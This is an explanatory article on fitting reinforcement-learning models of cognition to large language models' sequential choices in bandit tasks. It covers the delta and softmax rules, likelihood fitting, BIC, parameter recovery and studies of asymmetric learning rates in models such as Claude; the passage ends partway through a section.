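# Fitting Cognitive Reinforcement-Learning Models to Language Models' Sequential Choices

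## A language model as the participant in a learning experiment

Psychologists study how people learn from reward by having them choose repeatedly between a few options whose payoffs they must learn by trying them. They describe the choices with a reinforcement-learning model, which in its simplest form consists of two short equations. One updates the estimated value of an option after each outcome, and the other converts the values into the probability of the next choice. Fitting the model means searching for the parameters, such as a learning rate, that make the participant's actual choices most probable. Since 2022, researchers have given experiments of this kind to large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude that generate text by predicting how a passage continues, and have then fitted the same equations to the answers.

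A fitting study uses reinforcement-learning equations to describe a language model's choices from the outside, without training the model. Developers use reinforcement learning in a different sense when they train language models with it, which changes a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, make the same distinction between reinforcement learning as a class of algorithms for solving a problem and as a mathematical model of how an animal or a person decides.

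### The bandit task

The standard experiment is called a bandit task, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses as its running example a version in which a participant repeatedly chooses between several machines. Each machine pays 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise pays 0. The participant does not know the probabilities and sees only what the chosen machine paid. The paper illustrates this with a two-armed bandit, with 1,000 choices between a machine that pays off 20% of the time and one that pays off 80%.

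The task is simple but poses a dilemma. A player who settles early may choose the worse machine because of a lucky start, but every trial spent checking the other machine risks giving up a reward. The task also suits modelling, because each choice depends on everything that happened before it. Two participants rarely reach trial 40 with the same history, and Wilson and Collins point out that averaging, the usual method of analysis, works less well on such data.

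### How the task becomes text

To run a learning experiment on a language model, the experimenter writes a program that turns each trial into text. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) did this with Claude v1.3, a model now several generations old, in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*. Their prompt, the text the model receives, starts with instructions explaining that the player will visit four casinos 24 times each, that every casino has two slot machines that pay either 0.5 dollars or nothing, and that the goal is to collect as much as possible over the 96 visits. Next comes a list of past visits, with the machine, casino and payout for each. The prompt ends with a question about which of two machines to play now, followed by the start of an answer, "Machine", which the model completes with a letter. The program reads the letter, draws a win or a loss using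 that machine's probability of paying out, adds the result to the list and sends the whole text again. Schubert and colleagues ran the full set of 96 visits 50 times.

Small wording decisions can produce patterns in a model's choices that have nothing to do with reward. Schubert and colleagues labelled the machines with random letters, excluded U and I because those letters are also words, and randomised the order of the labels. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, used the fixed names Planet X and Planet Y in a game about finding gold coins. Their three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and a DeepSeek model) almost always chose X first. The models had no outcomes to learn from on trial 1, so that preference must come from the label or its position in the text.

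Wang and colleagues also limited each answer to one token, a word or piece of a word, so the model could not write out its reasoning before choosing. They counted any answer other than X or Y as a failed trial with no reward. In *TextBandit* (2025), which offers two to five options, the feedback contains no numbers, only a sentence stating whether the model earned a reward. Such variants may not be interchangeable. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) acknowledged that their model might have behaved differently if they had changed the program that generated the tasks.

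The model's weights do not change during the experiment, so anything it learns about the machines comes from the list in the prompt. This is in-context learning, which Binz and Schulz describe as picking up on patterns in the string of words that the model has to complete. Deleting the list erases what the model has learned, so a researcher can get a fresh participant by starting again with an empty list.

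A run is one complete pass through the task, and studies usually treat each run as one simulated participant. Wang and colleagues collected 200 runs of 100 trials for every condition. This convention is convenient but imprecise, because 200 people differ in age, memory and temperament, whereas 200 runs of GPT-4.1 share one set of weights and differ only in the task's random draws, whatever the program shuffles and any randomness in generating the answers. More runs therefore give a more precise picture of one system without adding other systems to the sample.

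### The delta rule and the softmax rule

The equation for learning is the delta rule, also known as the Rescorla–Wagner model. Let V be the current estimate of an option's value and r the reward it has just paid. Then

V ← V + α(r − V)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error added to the estimate. The estimate never changes if α = 0 and always equals the latest reward if α = 1. In the standard version, the estimate for the option the participant did not choose stays the same.

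Repeated updates make V a weighted average of an option's past outcomes, plus a fading trace of its starting value. The weights shrink by a constant factor with each step back in time. With α = 0.3, the latest outcome has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the one before that about 0.15. With α = 0.1, the weights are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, so a lower learning rate means that choices depend on a much longer stretch of past outcomes.

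The equation for choosing is the softmax rule. For two options A and B,

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_A − V_B)))

Here β is the inverse temperature, which controls how strictly choices follow the learned values. At β = 0, both options are equally likely whatever their values. When β is large, even a small difference in value makes the higher-valued option almost certain to be chosen.

Suppose that both options start at V = 0.5, with α = 0.3 and β = 5, and that the participant picks A. If A wins (r = 1), the prediction error is 0.5 and the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. The advantage over B is 0.15, β turns that into 0.75, and the probability of choosing A again comes to about 0.68. If A loses (r = 0), the estimate falls to 0.35 and the probability of repeating to about 0.32. Another choice of A extends the example:

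| Outcomes of A so far | Value of A | Probability of choosing A next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| win | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| loss | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| win, then win | 0.755 | 0.78 |
| win, then loss | 0.455 | 0.44 |
| loss, then win | 0.545 | 0.56 |

The value learned from one win and one loss depends on which came last. To fit the model, the researcher takes the observed choices and outcomes and searches for the α and β that give those choices the highest probability.

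The starting value affects how the reinforcement-learning model responds to losses. Schubert and colleagues started at the average reward, as the example does, so a first loss lowers the estimate. Wang and colleagues started at zero, so a first loss produces a prediction error of 0 − 0 and leaves the estimate unchanged. Because their rewards are never negative, an option that has won even once also keeps a higher value than an untried option, however many losses follow. The units of reward also affect the inverse temperature, β. Because β multiplies a difference in value, recording a win as 0.5 instead of 1 doubles the β needed to produce the same choices, so comparisons of β across studies have to account for the units.

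### Two things called temperature

Language models have their own temperature, called the sampling temperature. To produce a token, the model assigns a score to every candidate, divides the scores by the temperature, and turns the results into probabilities with a softmax. Higher temperatures flatten the probabilities and make the output more varied. At a temperature of zero, the model always produces the top-scoring token.

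Sampling temperature and inverse temperature (β) are easy to confuse because their formulas are similar, but a higher sampling temperature means more randomness and a higher inverse temperature means less. The researcher sets the sampling temperature before the experiment, and it affects how the model samples tokens. The inverse temperature is a parameter in the equations that describe the choices, and the researcher estimates it afterwards. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, a study of human learners, uses the term "value sensitivity" for β.

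Wang and colleagues ran their models at sampling temperatures of 0, 1 and 2, together with changes to a related setting that cuts off unlikely tokens, and estimated the inverse temperature from the models' choices. When both planets gave rewards equally often, the average inverse temperature stayed between 4.998 and 4.999. When one planet was better, it stayed above 4.98, except for Gemini-2.5 at a sampling temperature of 2, where it fell to 0.93. Raising the sampling temperature therefore mostly left the fitted parameter unchanged. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate was capped at 5. A drop in the best-fitting value from 30 to 8 would still have given an estimate of 5. The DeepSeek model's behaviour did change at the highest setting. When the planets were equally rewarding, it stayed with a planet after about 85% of losses, compared with 96% or more at lower settings.

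Binz and Schulz set the sampling temperature to zero to get deterministic answers, and Schubert and colleagues did the same. The same prompt then gives the same answer, so any variation in the choices comes from the outcomes and labels in the text. The drawback is that a model that assigns machine B a probability of 51% gives the same answer as one that assigns it nearly 100%.

β can also mean something different when the participant is a language model. Wilson and Collins describe a human participant's occasional choice of the lower-valued option as a mistake or as exploration. A language model sampled at temperature zero chooses without randomness, so a moderate β measures how often its answers depart from the delta rule's predictions.

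### Where the practice came from

Mathematical psychologists built the first models of this type around 1950. William Estes published his stimulus-sampling theory in 1950, and Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller followed with a linear-operator model in 1951. Researchers began to shift from fitting learning curves to describing the process behind them. The Rescorla–Wagner model, published in 1972, owed much of its success to its account of blocking. In blocking, an animal that has fully learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone added to the light, because the food is no longer a surprise.

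*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the rule into an algorithm for machines in the 1980s, and how neuroscientists found in the 1990s that many dopamine neurons in macaques fire much like that algorithm's prediction error. The finding became central to computational psychiatry, which tries to describe mental illness as a disorder of particular computations. *Computational Psychiatry* (Adams, Huys and Roiser, 2015) uses depression and schizophrenia as its two examples.

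Schulz and Dayan (2020), in *Computational Psychiatry for Computers*, asked how far the concerns of computational psychiatry could help to study the flaws of artificial devices. Two years later, Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, a battery of psychological experiments that included a bandit task. They preferred tasks generated trial by trial to famous short puzzles, which might have appeared in the model's training data. They analysed the bandit choices with regressions, whereas Schubert and colleagues used the delta rule.

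### Two readings of a fit

A fitted parameter can be read as a summary of behaviour or as part of a claim about the algorithm that produced it. As a summary, α = 0.3 means that the choices depended on recent outcomes much as they would if the participant were averaging outcomes with that learning rate, whatever process actually produced them. The stronger reading is that the system holds a value for each option and corrects it by that fraction of the prediction error. Wilson and Collins allow for descriptive models that summarise the data without explaining them, but they also call models "algorithmic hypotheses" about how behaviour comes about.

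Papers on language models blur the distinction between describing a model's behavior and identifying the algorithm that produces it. Schubert and colleagues make only a weak claim when they call the fitted values "a window into the behavior of the agent", but they also write that in-context learning "implements an asymmetric updating rule", which is a claim about the algorithm. Wang and colleagues present their fit as a mechanistic explanation, while allowing that language models may not have cognition in a biological sense.

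Research on people gives reasons to be careful with the bolder reading. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) had 291 participants aged 8 to 30 complete three learning tasks in one session and fitted a model to each task. The average learning rate for good outcomes was 0.07 in one task, 0.22 in another and 0.77 in the third. Participants' decision noise carried over between tasks to some degree, but there was no evidence that their learning rates did. A learning rate of 0.3 therefore describes a participant in a particular task, and we can't assume the same participant would have that rate in another. A good fit doesn't guarantee accurate parameters either. In *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, Nassar and Gold (2013) fitted common learning models to simulated data and found that a model missing a component could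 pass the standard checks and still return biased parameters.

The delta rule needs only one running value per option and can discard each outcome after use. A language model receives and processes the complete list of outcomes on every trial, so it could make similar choices without keeping a running value, by counting wins or giving more weight to the last few lines. The delta rule can still summarize the language model's choices, because a summary doesn't depend on how the model made them.

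## Estimating the parameters and checking that they can be recovered

Even as a summary of behaviour, a learning rate is useful only if the choices narrow it to a small range of values. Some sequences of choices are compatible with almost any value, but the fitting program still returns a number.

### The likelihood of a list of choices

Fitting starts from the likelihood, the probability of the participant's actual choices under the reinforcement-learning model with a particular α and β. A program goes through the trials in order. On each trial, it applies the softmax rule to the current option values to find the probability of the choice the participant made, then uses the outcome to update the chosen option's value. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities.

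Suppose a participant picks A and wins, picks A and loses, picks B and wins, and then picks B again. With both values starting at 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 5, the calculation runs as follows:

| Trial | Choice and outcome | Value of A before the choice | Value of B before the choice | Probability of the choice | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, win | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 2 | A, loss | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.68 | −0.39 |
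| 3 | B, win | 0.455 | 0.50 | 0.56 | −0.59 |
| 4 | B | 0.455 | 0.65 | 0.73 | −0.32 |

The four probabilities multiply to 0.137. Random guessing would give 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, so the delta rule predicts this sequence better than chance. Raising α to 0.6 while keeping β at 5 increases the likelihood to 0.266, so 0.6 is the better of the two estimates.

In practice, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. Wilson and Collins recommend this because a product of many small numbers can round to zero. For example, the probability of any particular sequence of 1,100 fair coin flips is about 10⁻³³¹, too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent. The log-likelihood here is −1.99, the sum of the last column.

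### Searching for the best values

Maximum-likelihood estimation picks the parameter values with the highest log-likelihood. With two parameters, a program can try every combination on a fine grid. With more parameters, it usually starts from one set of values and keeps adjusting them to improve the fit until no small change improves it further.

Zhu and colleagues proved that the fitting problem is not convex, so this search can stop at a point that is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. Finding the best point with certainty could, in the worst case, take time that grows exponentially with the number of trials. Wilson and Collins suggest repeating the search from many random starting points, keeping the best result, and checking that further starting points no longer improve it.

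Zhu and colleagues offer an alternative. The delta rule makes the weights on past rewards decay steadily with age, but their method first requires only that older rewards never get more weight than newer ones. This turns the task into a convex problem that standard software can solve. In their tests, the method performed about as well as the best existing methods and took much less computing time.

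### Priors, hierarchies and pooled runs

Short runs often contain too little information to determine the parameters. A researcher can add information through a prior, a distribution describing which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data. Maximum a posteriori estimation then finds the values that maximise the log-likelihood plus the logarithm of the prior.

Schubert and colleagues used this method, fitting each of their 50 runs separately. Their prior for learning rates, a beta distribution with both parameters at 1.1, is almost flat, with a log density only about 0.3 lower at α = 0.01 than at α = 0.5. Their prior for the inverse temperature, a gamma distribution with parameters 1.2 and 5, has more influence. If 5 is the scale, the prior mean is 6, and doubling β from 10 to 20 lowers the log prior by about 1.9. The fit then favors the larger value only if it raises the log-likelihood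 of the choices by more than that.

A hierarchical Bayesian fit estimates the prior from the data. Each run has its own parameters, drawn from a shared distribution whose centre and spread the program also estimates. Estimates for runs with little information end up close to the centre. Wang and colleagues fitted their 200 runs per condition this way, using a prior on the spread that assumed the runs would be similar. If the centre for learning rates is 0.16, a typical spread under that prior puts about two-thirds of runs between 0.12 and 0.21. Assuming similarity is more reasonable for repeated runs of one language model than for 200 people, but it means that some of the agreement between the estimates comes from the prior.

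Pooling goes further and gives all runs the same parameters. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025), in *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, tested four language models available in early 2024 (versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral) on five bandit tasks with two prompt wordings. They ran each combination 30 times and estimated one set of parameters from all 30 runs, resetting the option values to 0.5 at the start of each run. Pooling provides far more choices per estimate, but the estimate may not describe any individual run. If half the runs followed a learning rate of 0.1 and half a rate of 0.9, the pooled estimate could fall between the two.

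How researchers handle invalid answers also affects which data are fitted. Hayes and colleagues removed 1,401 answers (1.36% of all choices) that did not follow the required format, and 1,204 of these came from a single task. Wang and colleagues kept invalid answers in the data as unrewarded trials.

### What an extra parameter has to earn

Adding parameters almost always improves the fit, even if they capture only noise. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a model with one parameter per choice, which fits perfectly and predicts nothing. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this with a penalty:

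BIC = k ln N − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, N is the number of choices, and L is the likelihood at the fitted values. A lower BIC is better. For a run of 96 choices, an extra parameter adds ln 96, or about 4.56, to the BIC, so it has to raise the log-likelihood by more than about 2.3 to lower the BIC overall.

The gain in fit needed to justify another parameter grows slowly with the amount of data. One task in Hayes and colleagues' study has 88 choices per run, so 30 pooled runs contain 2,640. If N counts all of them, the required gain is about 3.9, or 0.0015 per choice, compared with 0.024 per choice in a single run of 96. A pooled fit can therefore justify a parameter for a regularity too weak to show up in any single run.

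Schubert and colleagues converted BIC into a posterior probability, which expresses how strongly the data favour each candidate if all were equally plausible beforehand:

P(model m) ≈ exp(−BIC_m / 2) / Σ exp(−BIC_i / 2)

The sum runs over all the candidates. Schubert and colleagues compared the standard delta rule with a version that has separate learning rates for better-than-expected and worse-than-expected outcomes, and the two-rate version had an average probability of 0.93. In a single run, 0.93 corresponds to a log-likelihood gain of about 4.9 over 96 choices. If the second learning rate brings no improvement, the simpler version's probability is only about 0.91, whereas the two-rate version's probability can come arbitrarily close to 1.

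These probabilities add up to 1 across the candidates, so a high value only means that a model did better than the others. Neither of Schubert and colleagues' candidates included a tendency to repeat choices, which can be mistaken for unequal learning rates.

### The trade-off between learning rate and inverse temperature

Different parameter values can predict nearly the same choices. If two options start at 0.5 and A wins, A's value rises by α × 0.5 and the softmax rule multiplies that rise by β. The next choice therefore depends only on the product αβ. With α = 0.2 and β = 10 the product is 2, and with α = 0.4 and β = 5 it is also 2. The predictions separate only as more outcomes arrive:

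| Outcomes of A so far | Probability of A with α = 0.2, β = 10 | Probability of A with α = 0.4, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| win | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| loss | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| win, then loss | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| two wins | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| ten wins | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The pattern follows from Zhu and colleagues' equations, in which the latest reward has a weight of αβ in the next choice, the reward before it αβ(1 − α), and the one before that αβ(1 − α)². A participant's immediate reaction to a reward therefore gives only the product αβ. Estimating α separately requires measuring how quickly a reward's influence fades.

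That can take a lot of data. Suppose a participant has α = 0.2 and β = 10. Each choice made after two wins adds an average of only 0.0026 to the log-likelihood advantage of these true values over α = 0.4 and β = 5, so reaching a difference of 1 takes about 400 such choices. After ten wins, about 22 choices are enough. A design with long streaks on one option therefore separates the parameters better than one in which wins and losses keep alternating.

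The trade-off matters when researchers compare language models. If the fits give one model a higher learning rate and a lower inverse temperature than another, the two may still have learned in much the same way, because different combinations of these parameters can fit the same choices almost equally well.

### Choices that are too regular

Very consistent choices cause a related problem. In the four-trial example, the participant stayed after a win and switched after a loss. After A's win and loss, its value is 0.5(1 − α²), which is below B's 0.5 for any learning rate above zero. The delta rule therefore gives the chosen option the higher value on every trial after the first. Raising β always improves the fit, so no finite β is best. With α = 0.3, the likelihood is 0.14 at β = 5 and 0.45 at β = 50, and it approaches a limit of 0.5 because the first choice is a coin flip. As β grows, the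 choices also provide less and less information about α.

Longer runs do not necessarily make β easier to estimate. When A's value exceeds B's by 0.5, the model picks A with a probability of 0.993 at β = 10 and 0.99995 at β = 20. Given 100 such choices, about half of participants with β = 10 would pick A every time, and their data would look the same as those of a participant with β = 20.

In such cases, the reported estimate depends on the researcher's settings. Without a limit, the estimate grows until the search stops. A prior keeps it at some moderate value. With a hard limit, the estimate stops at the limit, as happened with the cap of 5 in Wang and colleagues' study. Wilson and Collins write that a solution at the boundary is "often, but not always, a red flag".

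### Parameter recovery

Researchers can find out whether a design determines the parameters by running it on artificial participants whose parameters they know. The procedure, called parameter recovery, has four steps:

1. Choose values of α and β that cover the range found in the real data.
2. Have the reinforcement-learning model play the actual task, with the same number of trials, drawing each choice at random from its softmax probabilities.
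3. Fit the model to these artificial choices exactly as if they came from a participant.
4. Repeat this many times and plot the recovered values against the true ones.

Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times with their 1,000-trial bandit. Agreement was fairly good overall and best for β between 1 and 10. Outside that range, the learning-rate estimates also got worse.

Those results do not apply directly to language-model studies. Schubert and colleagues' runs have only 24 choices for each pair of machines, and in two of the four casinos both machines pay equally often. In Hayes and colleagues' study, the β estimates averaged 17.9 in the phase with feedback (confidence interval 10.5 to 25.4). Hayes and colleagues scaled rewards to between 0 and 1, so their β is in the same units as Wilson and Collins's, and the whole interval is above the range in which β is recovered well. Their pooled data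 and different tasks might make recovery easier, but only a recovery analysis of those tasks could confirm this.

Studies of human learners often report these checks. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* describes 200 simulated datasets in which true and recovered learning rates correlated at 0.948. A high correlation can hide a consistent bias, since estimates that were all 0.2 too high would still correlate perfectly with the true values. This is one reason Wilson and Collins recommend plotting the values. They also advise checking whether the recovered parameters correlate with each other. If the true values of α and β were independent but the recovered ones are not, the fit is trading one parameter off against the other.

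Recovery tests can also show how much leaving out a component distorts the estimates. Wilson and Collins simulated learners who preferred one side regardless of reward and fitted them with and without a term for that preference. Leaving it out made the estimates of both α and β much less accurate, because the systematic preference was treated as noise. Hayes and colleagues included such a term for the first option listed in the prompt. Its average value was 1.18, so their language models would choose the first of two equally valued options about 76% of the time. The models fitted by Schubert and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues have no such term.

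Even perfect recovery shows only that the task and the fitting program can measure a learning rate in a system that has one, because the artificial participants follow the delta rule. Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best-case scenario.

### Model recovery and the confusion matrix

A similar test checks whether BIC can identify the model that generated the data. The researcher simulates data from every candidate, fits all the candidates to each simulated dataset, and records which one has the best BIC. The results form a confusion matrix, with a row for each generating model and a column for each selected model. If the comparison works perfectly, all the nonzero entries lie on the diagonal.

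Wilson and Collins tested five models: random choice, staying after wins and switching after losses, the delta rule, a tendency to repeat recent choices, and the delta rule combined with that tendency. When the simulated choices were noisy, BIC always selected the random-choice model for data simulated from it, but selected the combined model for only 30% of the datasets simulated from that model. Less noise made the models much easier to tell apart. If a language model chooses very consistently, it may therefore be easier to compare cognitive models of its choices but harder to estimate β.

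A researcher with real data knows which model won and needs to read the matrix in the other direction, to infer which model generated the data. Random choice won on all of its own datasets, but it also won on many that other models had generated. When it won, the chance that it had generated the data was therefore only 54%. For the combined model the chance was 97%, because it rarely won on data from any other model.

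Hayes and colleagues ran this test on eight candidates and identified the correct one 66% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% by chance. When BIC selected the wrong model, it was almost always a simpler one that still had the right account of how rewards become values. Their tasks can therefore distinguish between learning only from the rewards themselves and learning partly from how each reward compares with the alternative. They are less reliable for deciding whether a second learning rate or a second inverse temperature is needed. Because these errors favor simpler models, a complex winner is more believable than a simple one.

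The parameter values used in the simulations affect the result, since two models can behave differently in one range of values and alike in another. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, another study of people, deals with this by simulating all 12 of its candidate models with the values estimated from its participants.

### Simulating the fitted model

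BIC only ranks the candidate models, and all of them may be poor. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017) argue in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* that researchers should also simulate the fitted models and reject any that cannot generate the observed behaviour.

Such failures may not show in the likelihood, because the model predicts one choice at a time from the participant's own history. Wilson and Collins retell an example from Palminteri and colleagues, in which a reinforcement-learning agent plays a task where the better machine becomes the worse one partway through. Two simpler models are then fitted to the agent's choices. One only repeats recent choices, and the other stays after a win and switches after a loss. The repeating model fits better, because the agent tends to stay with an option for many trials in a row. But when the repeating model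 plays the task, it never learns to switch machines, since rewards have no effect on it.

A posterior predictive check guards against this. The researcher simulates complete runs with the fitted parameters and compares them with the real runs on measures such as the learning curve or the rate of switching after a loss. A model also fails the check if its simulations perform better than the agent. In another of Wilson and Collins's examples, a model that used information unavailable to the agent predicted the agent's choices with high likelihood, but its simulated learning curve was better than the agent's.

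A rough calculation applies the same idea to Wang and colleagues' fit. When both planets give a reward 25% of the time, the estimated value of a planet averages about 0.25 if a win counts as 1. Staying is most likely if the other planet's value is zero. Even then, with β at its cap of 5, the fitted model stays with a probability of at most about 0.78 on average. At the strictest sampling setting, DeepSeek's model stayed after 97% of losses and almost always after wins. Simulated runs would therefore switch several times more often than the real ones, so the capped model cannot reproduce the persistence it is meant to explain.

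### What counts as a sample

Repeated runs all sample the same model with the same prompt, so a statistical test on them supports conclusions only about that combination. Schubert and colleagues compared learning rates for good and bad outcomes across their 50 runs of Claude v1.3 and obtained a t-statistic of 20.1 with 49 degrees of freedom. This is strong evidence that further runs with the same prompt would show the same difference, but it is no evidence about other language models or about Claude v1.3 with different instructions.

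At a sampling temperature of zero, some runs can even be identical for the first few trials. With Wang and colleagues' fixed planet names, only the rewards could then differ between runs. When each planet gives a reward 25% of the time, the chance of getting no reward in the first five trials is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, whichever planets the model visits. Around 47 of 200 runs would therefore reach trial 6 with the same prompt, and a fully deterministic model would give the same answer in all of them.

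Many runs also provide little information about how quickly new outcomes changed a model's preference. With equal planets, roughly two-thirds of DeepSeek's and Gemini's runs settled on a single planet for every choice after the early trials. When one planet was better, the share was above 90% in most settings. A run without switches mainly shows which planet the model preferred.

To compare their two prompts, Hayes and colleagues instead treated each combination of language model and task as one observation, which gave 20 pairs of estimates. This suits claims about language models in general better than counting each run as an observation. But the 20 pairs are not independent, since each of the four models appears five times, so the effective sample size for such claims is closer to four.

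They also tested their fits by estimating the parameters from 29 runs and predicting the choices in the remaining one. The results closely matched those from BIC. This is a fair test of whether the fit generalises to new outcomes, because the held-out run has its own reward draws. But the run comes from the same language model, so predicting it is not equivalent to predicting an unseen person's choices in a human study.

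### Which studies report the checks

Few studies that have fitted the delta rule to language models' bandit choices include recovery analyses. The table includes an earlier version of Hayes and colleagues' study, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024).

| Study | Fit | Parameter recovery | Model recovery | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schubert and colleagues | each run separately, with priors | not reported | not reported | same analysis of networks trained on the task |
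| Hayes and colleagues, 2024 version | 30 runs pooled | not reported | not reported | plots of the fit against the choices |
| Hayes and colleagues, 2025 version | 30 runs pooled | not in the main text | 66% correct among eight models | prediction of held-out runs, plots of the fit |
| Wang and colleagues | hierarchical, 200 runs per condition | not reported | not reported | reliability of the estimates for each run |

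The two versions of Hayes and colleagues' study indirectly suggest which parameters are well determined. Both report the same accuracy figures, but the average β in the feedback phase fell from 20.2 in the first to 17.9 in the second, while the learning rate for confirmatory outcomes with the standard prompt barely changed, from 0.483 to 0.488. A likelihood that is nearly flat in β would produce this pattern, although a change in the fitting procedure could also have contributed.

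Wang and colleagues found that estimates of the learning rate were highly reliable, whereas the reliability of the inverse temperature was close to zero when the planets gave equal rewards. High reliability does not show that parameters can be recovered, because a fit with a missing component can give estimates that are consistent with one another but wrong.

Hayes and colleagues have published their data and code, as have Wang and colleagues, but Schubert and colleagues withhold the link to theirs in their preprint. In parameter recovery, artificial participants supply all the choices, so no new answers from a language model are needed. Anyone could therefore run it for Schubert and colleagues' task using the reward probabilities, numbers of trials and priors in their paper.

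## Learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones

The standard delta rule has one learning rate for every outcome, so it assumes that equally large good and bad surprises move an option's value equally far. Many people's choices don't fit that assumption, and neither did those of the language models that Schubert and colleagues tested. The simplest way to relax it is to give the rule two learning rates:

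V ← V + α⁺(r − V) if r is greater than V

V ← V + α⁻(r − V) if r is less than V

In a bandit task that pays 1 or 0, every win is at least as good as expected and every loss at least as bad, so α⁺ is the learning rate for wins and α⁻ the learning rate for losses. If the two are equal, the model is the standard delta rule. Researchers call a learner optimistic if α⁺ is larger and pessimistic if α⁻ is larger.

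An optimistic learner in this sense really does expect too much. If a machine pays with probability p, its estimated value stops drifting when the average step up, α⁺p(1 − V), equals the average step down, α⁻(1 − p)V. The value at which this happens is

V = α⁺p / (α⁺p + α⁻(1 − p))

If the learning rates for good and bad outcomes, α⁺ and α⁻, are equal, the estimated value of a machine settles at p, its true probability of paying out. If α⁺ is twice α⁻, the estimate for a machine that pays out 25% of the time settles at 0.40. Only the ratio of the two rates affects this long-run value.

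### The asymmetry in people

Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, had 50 people in a brain scanner choose repeatedly between two abstract symbols. In two of the four pairs of symbols, one symbol won €0.50 on 25% of trials and the other on 75%. In the other two pairs, both symbols won equally often, either 25% or 75% of the time. The two-rate model described the choices better than the standard rule, even after the BIC penalty for its extra parameter. Its learning rates averaged 0.36 for wins and 0.22 for losses. In a second group of 35 people, a loss cost €0.50 instead of nothing, and the average rates were 0.45 and 0.18.

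These averages combine participants who learned differently. The standard rule fitted half of the first group better, and their two rates were almost equal when estimated separately (0.45 and 0.41). The other half had rates of 0.27 and 0.04, so their asymmetry came from nearly ignoring losses. The asymmetry was also visible in their choices, without fitting a model. When both symbols paid 25% of the time, these participants chose their preferred symbol on 73% of trials, compared with 62% for the rest. In simulations, the two-rate model came close to 73%, but the standard rule did not.

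*The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* (2022), a review, reports the same asymmetry across different contexts and species.

A win is both good news and a sign that the choice was right, and Lefebvre and colleagues could not tell which mattered. Showing people what the other option would have paid can separate the two, because a win on the unchosen option is good news about that option but counts against the choice. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017) and a later experiment by Chambon and colleagues (2020) both used this design. In both, people learned more from losses than from wins on the unchosen option. Chambon and colleagues also found that this asymmetry disappeared on trials where the choice was predetermined.

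### Claude in the four casinos

Schubert and colleagues took their first task from Lefebvre and colleagues. Their four casinos had the same payout probabilities as the four pairs of symbols in Lefebvre's task, and Claude v1.3 saw only the result of the machine it chose. Its performance improved about as much as people's. The average learning rates were 0.87 for wins and 0.10 for losses, a much larger gap than in people.

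Those figures come from the preprint. The conference version of Schubert and colleagues' paper calls the model Claude-1.2, gives rates of 0.86 and 0.08, and puts the two-rate model's posterior probability at 0.94 instead of 0.93. It also links to public code, which was withheld from the preprint.

The table shows what such rates mean for a machine that starts at 0.5, wins once and then keeps losing. Wins count as 1.

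| Outcomes so far | Standard rule, α = 0.3 | Average person (0.36 and 0.22) | Claude v1.3 (0.87 and 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one win | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| one win, one loss | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| one win, two losses | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| one win, six losses | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With Claude's fitted rates, the machine's value falls back below that of an untried machine only after six losses in a row. Even a machine that pays 25% of the time has only an 18% chance of six straight losses. Usually another win comes first and pushes the value back above 0.9. The fitted model therefore tends to stay with whichever machine pays out early.

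The published version adds seven language models: Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4 and four versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. All had a significantly higher learning rate for wins than for losses, though the gap varied in size. Claude also showed the asymmetry in six variants of the task, with two to four machines per casino and with losses that either cost money or paid nothing. The pattern therefore did not depend on one model or one payoff scheme, but newer models have since replaced all eight.

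### Outcomes of the machine not chosen

The second task, adapted from Chambon and colleagues, had 16 casinos with 40 trials each, and Claude played it 24 times. Each casino had its own prompt. In half of the casinos, one machine won 90% of the time and the other 60%. In the other half, the rates were 40% and 10%. A win added one point and a loss subtracted one. Half the casinos gave full feedback, meaning the prompt also included the outcome the other machine would have given.

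Schubert and colleagues fitted four learning rates to choices in the full-feedback casinos, one each for wins and losses on the chosen machine and on the unchosen one. Claude again learned more from wins than from losses on the chosen machine, but it learned more from losses than from wins on the unchosen one. Simple optimism cannot explain this result, because a learner that gave more weight to good news would learn more from wins on both machines.

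The four rates fall into two groups according to whether an outcome supports the choice:

| | Win | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen machine | confirmatory | disconfirmatory |
| Unchosen machine | disconfirmatory | confirmatory |

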